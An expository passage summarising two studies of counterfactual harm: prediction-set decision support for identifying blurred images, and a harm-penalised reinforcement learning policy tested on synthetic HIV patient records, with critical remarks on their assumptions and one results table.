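Software that advises people can also cause case-by-case harm. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied a system that helps people identify blurred images by shortening a list of 16 possible answers. This can raise their average accuracy, but the short list sometimes leaves out the right answer when the person would have found it alone. The system did some of this harm at every setting that shortened the list, and a 1% limit on the harm ruled out the most accurate settings. The estimates assume that removing wrong answers never makes a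 person miss the right one, an assumption nobody can check for an individual.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied a harm penalty to a sequence of medical decisions, using records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. The ordinary policy had an average outcome of 6.06 and left patients worse off than a reference treatment would have in 26.8% of decisions. With a moderate penalty, the average outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8.1%. The 16% drop in average outcome is substantial, although Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable.

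Calculating the harm rate requires assuming how strongly a patient's results under two treatments are correlated, since the records contain only one result for each decision. With the same penalty, the harm rate was 8.1% assuming no correlation and 11.3% assuming perfect correlation. The real uncertainty may be larger. The results table gives the ordinary policy a harm rate of 26.8% under every assumption, although the formula for harm depends on the correlation.
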